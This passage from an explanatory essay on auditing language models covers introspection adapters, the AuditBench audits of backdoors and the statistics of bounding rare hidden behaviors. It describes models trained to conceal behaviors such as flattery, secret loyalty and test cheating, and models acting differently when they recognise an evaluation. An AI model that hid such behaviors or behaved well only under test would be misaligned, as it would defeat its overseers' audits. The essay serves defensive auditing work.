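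To use this method for auditing, a tester must know the behavior and have the poisoned training data for the reversal step. Without that step, the reinforcement learning failed. Someone with the poisoned data could instead search it for the trigger. The method is partly trial and error, because the reward scores every guess. But a model with no stored knowledge of a trigger such as "brutally Scottish" would be very unlikely to propose it, so the training probably makes a stored association accessible.

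Other researchers avoid testing guesses by training models to describe their own hidden behaviors. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behavior. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behavior. They also used the adapter on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, though its training had included nothing like them. With the adapter, seven of the nine described their behavior correctly at least once.

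The descriptions never mentioned the trigger, which was the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, and fine-tuning had trained the models to write only the assistant's part. As the error-driven view predicts, a model can learn to respond to a trigger without learning to say what it is, because training never penalized it for being unable to.

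A wrong self-report can mislead an auditor more than no report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the general adapter on seven hidden behaviors and one control. For two of the behaviors, at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other unusual behavior. The researchers then trained a separate adapter for each model on that model's fine-tuning data. On average, these adapters described the behavior correctly at least once in five attempts for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the general adapter. False descriptions fell from 59% of answers to 29%. The researchers judged only whether an answer named the behavior, so these figures don't measure how often either kind of adapter would reveal a trigger.

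Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a model at several stages as it learned to answer in French after a trigger. Correct reports were rare until the backdoor worked reliably, then became common. This suggests that their adapters drew on what the model had learned as well as on the data.

Self-report in these models has little in common with human self-report beyond the name. People can often say, without special training, which hint reminded them of something, but these models need hundreds of labeled examples, their own training data or repeated rewards before their answers are useful. Even then, the answers may reflect that training as much as the stored behavior.

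### Auditing benchmarks and investigator agents

In practice, an auditor would combine several methods, and could use a language model to do so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to compare tools for this kind of audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers instilled each behavior through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

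An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with at most one additional tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as successful if any guess was right, a lenient standard. The table shows its success rates with some of the tools.

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target completes raw text without chat markers | 58.0% |
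| Target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer already begun for it | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changes to hidden states intended to increase honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs. The same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool supplies good evidence but doesn't help the agent reach the right conclusion. For example, with one model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

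Shenoy and colleagues also gave their adapter to this agent and report a 59% success rate, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. Since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion, the adapter's advantage may be very small.

Having the target write the user's messages is especially useful for finding triggers. One AuditBench behavior is to give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but with the tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the models treated employees of different companies. This method applies the principle behind Bullwinkel's leakage step to a cue defined by meaning. It worked even on a model whose behavior came from training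 only on the assistant's messages, so sampling the user's side of a conversation might reveal some triggers that self-reports leave out.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3% of the behaviors in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

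## What a test that finds nothing shows

If an auditor enters 3,000 prompts and the model behaves well every time, the result shows only that the hidden behavior is rarely or never accessible with cues like those in the test. The behavior may still be available in the weights, just as the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's students left blank may still have been available in memory.

Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The number of patients is the easiest of these to turn into an upper limit on the risk.

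### The rule of three

Let p be the share of prompts on which a behavior appears. If a tester draws n prompts independently, the chance of never seeing the behavior is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that a series of operations without a disaster does not prove that the operation is safe.

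For 3,000 clean prompts, the upper limit on the behavior's rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the behavior would appear about 10,000 times in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean prompts.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one such test in twenty would find nothing. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate can make later calculations less cautious, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting estimates. After 3,000 clean prompts, for example, two common ones give estimates of about 3,300 and 1,700 cases in ten million uses. The paper recommends using the available information instead.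 An auditor who knows that a model's training data included insecure code should start from a higher estimate than one who knows that it did not.

The rule also assumes that the grader recognizes the behavior whenever it appears. If the grader catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Cues missing from the test

The limit applies only to the distribution the tester drew prompts from. Suppose a fraction q of those prompts contain a trigger, the trigger produces the behavior with probability a, and the behavior never appears without it. The overall rate is then q × a. A clean test limits this product but may provide almost no information about a. If q is 1 in 100,000, a test of 3,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of including the trigger, so a clean result is almost as likely when a is 100% as when it is zero.

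This matters because real users may enter the trigger more often than testers did. An attacker who knows the trigger can enter it every time, and a company that sells fishing equipment may deploy the model where most prompts mention fish.

The recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that the limit can be far too low for other prompts. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight plain questions and found no harmful ones, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for those questions. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers about the fishing trip were harmful, more than twenty times the limit.

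A tester can calculate a separate limit for each kind of prompt. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups such as patients of one age or sex. An auditor can do the same by counting only the prompts that contain a particular cue. If 30 of 3,000 clean prompts mention fishing, the limit for fishing prompts is 10%, although the overall limit is 0.1%. If no prompts mention fishing, the test sets no limit for fishing prompts.

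### Many answers to one prompt

Even a prompt with the right cue can produce a clean answer, because models usually sample their answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no wording meant to get around their safety training. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

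| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these hits may be grading errors. Another language model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as hits. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's figure is much lower.

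Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, but for one rewording the estimate was 19%. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more often. So sampling thousands of answers to one wording is a poor substitute for testing several wordings.

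### Measuring probabilities too small to count

Until the behavior first appears, a tester who counts answers learns only an upper limit on its probability. The model's token probabilities give the exact probability of any particular text, however unlikely. When Satvaty and colleagues added a document before the opening of Keats's ode, Llama's chance of continuing it correctly rose about 250,000-fold, to 1 in 6,700. A tester who sampled 1,000 answers with the document and 1,000 without it would probably have counted no correct continuations in either set and concluded that the document made no difference.

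This method requires knowing the exact text to look for. When a behavior can take many forms, researchers can use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. Each answer x that shows the behavior counts with the weight

w(x) = P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

and the estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn. Suppose the altered model misbehaves half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely in the original. The estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the altered model gives about 250 examples to work with, while 500 from the original would probably give none.

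Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a vector to the hidden states to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But if the altered model rarely misbehaves in some of the ways the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, even if the tester sees plenty of bad behavior.

Later methods can estimate smaller probabilities. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's weights to make the event more likely. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their simplest setting, where the event was the appearance of particular tokens, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. It needs no examples of the behavior,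 but it does need a score that shows when the model is getting closer to it. The models tested were small, with at most 2.6 billion weights.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and generates many answers at once. At intervals, it groups the unfinished answers by the model's hidden states. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, so that more of the sampling goes to unusual answers. It also adjusts each answer's weight so that the estimate is correct on average, however the tester forms the groups.

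All these methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a behavior, so they do not help when the prompt lacks the cue. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the harder problem of estimating how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next token. It uses very small models whose true rates earlier researchers had measured on about four billion random inputs. For the rarest tokens, methods that searched for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero, although such inputs existed. An automated search that finds no trigger can therefore be as misleading as a test that finds no hidden behavior.

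Parulekar and Liu also tested methods that avoid this failure by estimating how often the model's hidden states would produce the token. One tended to overestimate the rates of rare events. Their own method was less biased, but its estimates were sometimes far too low because the distribution it assumed for hidden states did not fit the extremes well. A rare trigger could produce the kind of hidden state that such a distribution misses.

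### Forecasting from a small sample

Small probabilities can also help a tester predict failures that have not yet appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behavior. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and rank the prompts. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach a given score should fall along a straight line. If one prompt in n reaches the score ψ, then

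ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n. In the made-up example below, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they reach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

All 1,000 prompts in a test could produce clean answers, even if the forecast implies that a few prompts among 100,000 would fail fairly often. Even without such prompts, a failure can become likely when the model answers enough prompts. If each of ten million prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

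The researchers tested their forecasts on prompts that asked Claude models and their pretrained versions how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

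Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Their method also works only if high scores in the test help predict even higher ones. If a planted backdoor responds only to its full trigger, prompts without the trigger score the same as they would in a clean model, and extrapolating from those scores gives no warning. The method is more promising for a fuzzy trigger, because fragments of the trigger might raise the probability of the behavior before anyone sees the behavior itself.

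### Choosing test prompts

No statistical method can make up for a cue that is missing from the prompts, so the choice of prompts matters more than their number. Each of the three views of triggers suggests different prompts, and an auditor who does not know which view fits a model should use all three kinds. The table gives examples for a model whose training data include some insecure code.

| Test prompt | Reason to include it | Example |
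|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question in the format of one training dataset | Restores part of the training context | Ask for a wish, with the answer as a Python string |
| An ordinary question with a rare string or phrase found mainly in one dataset | Points to few other behaviors | Add a function name that appears almost only in the coding data |
| Two weak cues from the same dataset | May single out a behavior that neither cue does alone | Say that the user is a programmer, and provide a template to fill in |
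| A pair of prompts that differ in one feature | Shows which feature controls the behavior | Keep the template, but replace Python with another language |

The number of prompts grows quickly. If a developer has 200 datasets and takes five phrases and three formats from each, there are 1,600 single cues. Pairing each phrase with each format from the same dataset adds 3,000 combinations. Collecting 30 answers for each of these 4,600 cues takes 138,000 answers and gives the audit a 96% chance of catching any given cue that triggers the behavior 10% of the time. For a cue that triggers it 1% of the time, the audit would need ten times as many answers to have about the same chance. Testing every possible pair of the 1,600 single cues, including pairs from different datasets, would take about 38 million answers even at 30 per pair.

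Testing only pairs of cues from the same dataset is a reasonable way to reduce the number of tests for accidental triggers, because the parts of these triggers usually come from the same examples. The Hitler persona, for instance, required both an answer format and a particular kind of system prompt, which had appeared together in training. Each cue should also be tested in several wordings, since changing one word could stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from rejecting a correct sum.

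In an audit this large, some bad answers will be unrelated to any trigger. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of all prompts would produce about 138 such answers. The auditor should repeat any prompt that gets a bad answer, and also try it on a version of the model from before the suspect training. If the earlier version misbehaves just as often, that training did not create the behavior.

### Lessons from interviewing witnesses

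In the 1980s, Edward Geiselman, Ronald Fisher and colleagues used ideas about retrieval cues to develop the cognitive interview, a method of questioning witnesses to crimes. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene and their own state of mind, report every detail however minor, tell the events in a different order, and describe them from another person's position. Picturing the scene relies on encoding specificity. Changing the order or viewpoint relies on the idea that a memory has many parts, so a detail may be accessible by one route but not another.

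*The cognitive interview* (1999) is a meta-analysis of 55 comparisons involving nearly 2,500 people. People given a cognitive interview reported many more correct details than people given a control interview (0.87 standard deviations) and somewhat more incorrect ones (0.28). Accuracy was about the same, with 85% of details correct in cognitive interviews and 82% in standard ones. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, again found a large gain in correct details and a small increase in errors.

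Better access to memory may not explain the whole gain. In a meta-analysis of a version of the interview that witnesses complete by themselves, Horry (2020) notes that an increase in both correct and incorrect details suggests people become more willing to report details they are unsure of. Similarly, a leading prompt in an audit could make a model produce bad behavior that its training did not create. For example, an ordinary model may play a villain if the system prompt asks for one. An auditor can check for this by giving the same prompt to a model without the training in question, a comparison that an interviewer cannot make with a witness.

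An interviewer also adds cues in stages rather than all at once, and part-list cueing suggests why an auditor should do the same. Seeing some words from a studied list may make the rest harder to recall, either because the words shown compete with the missing ones or because they disrupt the order in which a person would have searched. Under both explanations, the missing words are still in memory.

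A model may behave well when an auditor puts ten suspected cues into one prompt, even if one of those cues would trigger the hidden behavior on its own. The other cues may weaken its effect, just as Tülu denied fewer true facts when earlier exchanges came before the question. Auditors who combine cues to save time should therefore also test them singly and in pairs.

### The test as a cue

The test prompts in an audit may contain invented companies, multiple-choice questions or unusually neat dilemmas, and they often come without any earlier conversation. If these features of the context accompanied good behavior in training, they can become cues for it, even if no one intended this. In the sleeper-agent experiments, researchers deliberately created such a cue by pairing the year 2023 with secure code.

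Recent models can also recognize tests that carry no such label. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on testing the model, OpenAI wrote that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it. But if the model does, the 3/n limit applies only to prompts that it takes for tests, and adding more such prompts will not correct the error.

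An auditor can study evaluation awareness like any other cue, by taking one request and varying only how much it resembles a test, for example by replacing an invented company with realistic files and an ordinary conversation. If the behavior becomes more common in more realistic prompts, the clean results from the artificial version are unreliable. If the rate stays the same, the resemblance to a test may not affect the model, or the model may have recognized every version as a test.

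Testing on prompts from real use avoids much of this problem. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or a small trial release, and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after the full release. This would also reveal cues that nobody thought to include, but only after users had started entering them.

### Who can know the cues

The main objection to choosing prompts this way is that testers can't guess cues from data they have never seen. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to ask about a fishing trip. This objection is largely correct for outside auditors, though they can recover some training text by prompting a model with template markers.

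Developers are in a better position because they have the data. They can find phrases and formats that appear mostly in one dataset, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu's public data, and use them in prompts. They could also give an outside auditor a list of these features without releasing the data.

The reply is strongest for post-training, where the datasets are relatively small and separate. It is weaker for pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor and there is too much text for anyone to read. A program could search that text for rare strings that recur in many documents, but it would miss triggers that depend on meaning and those that never appear in the data. Testing also has theoretical limits. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier that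 no tester with realistic computing power could find by trying inputs.
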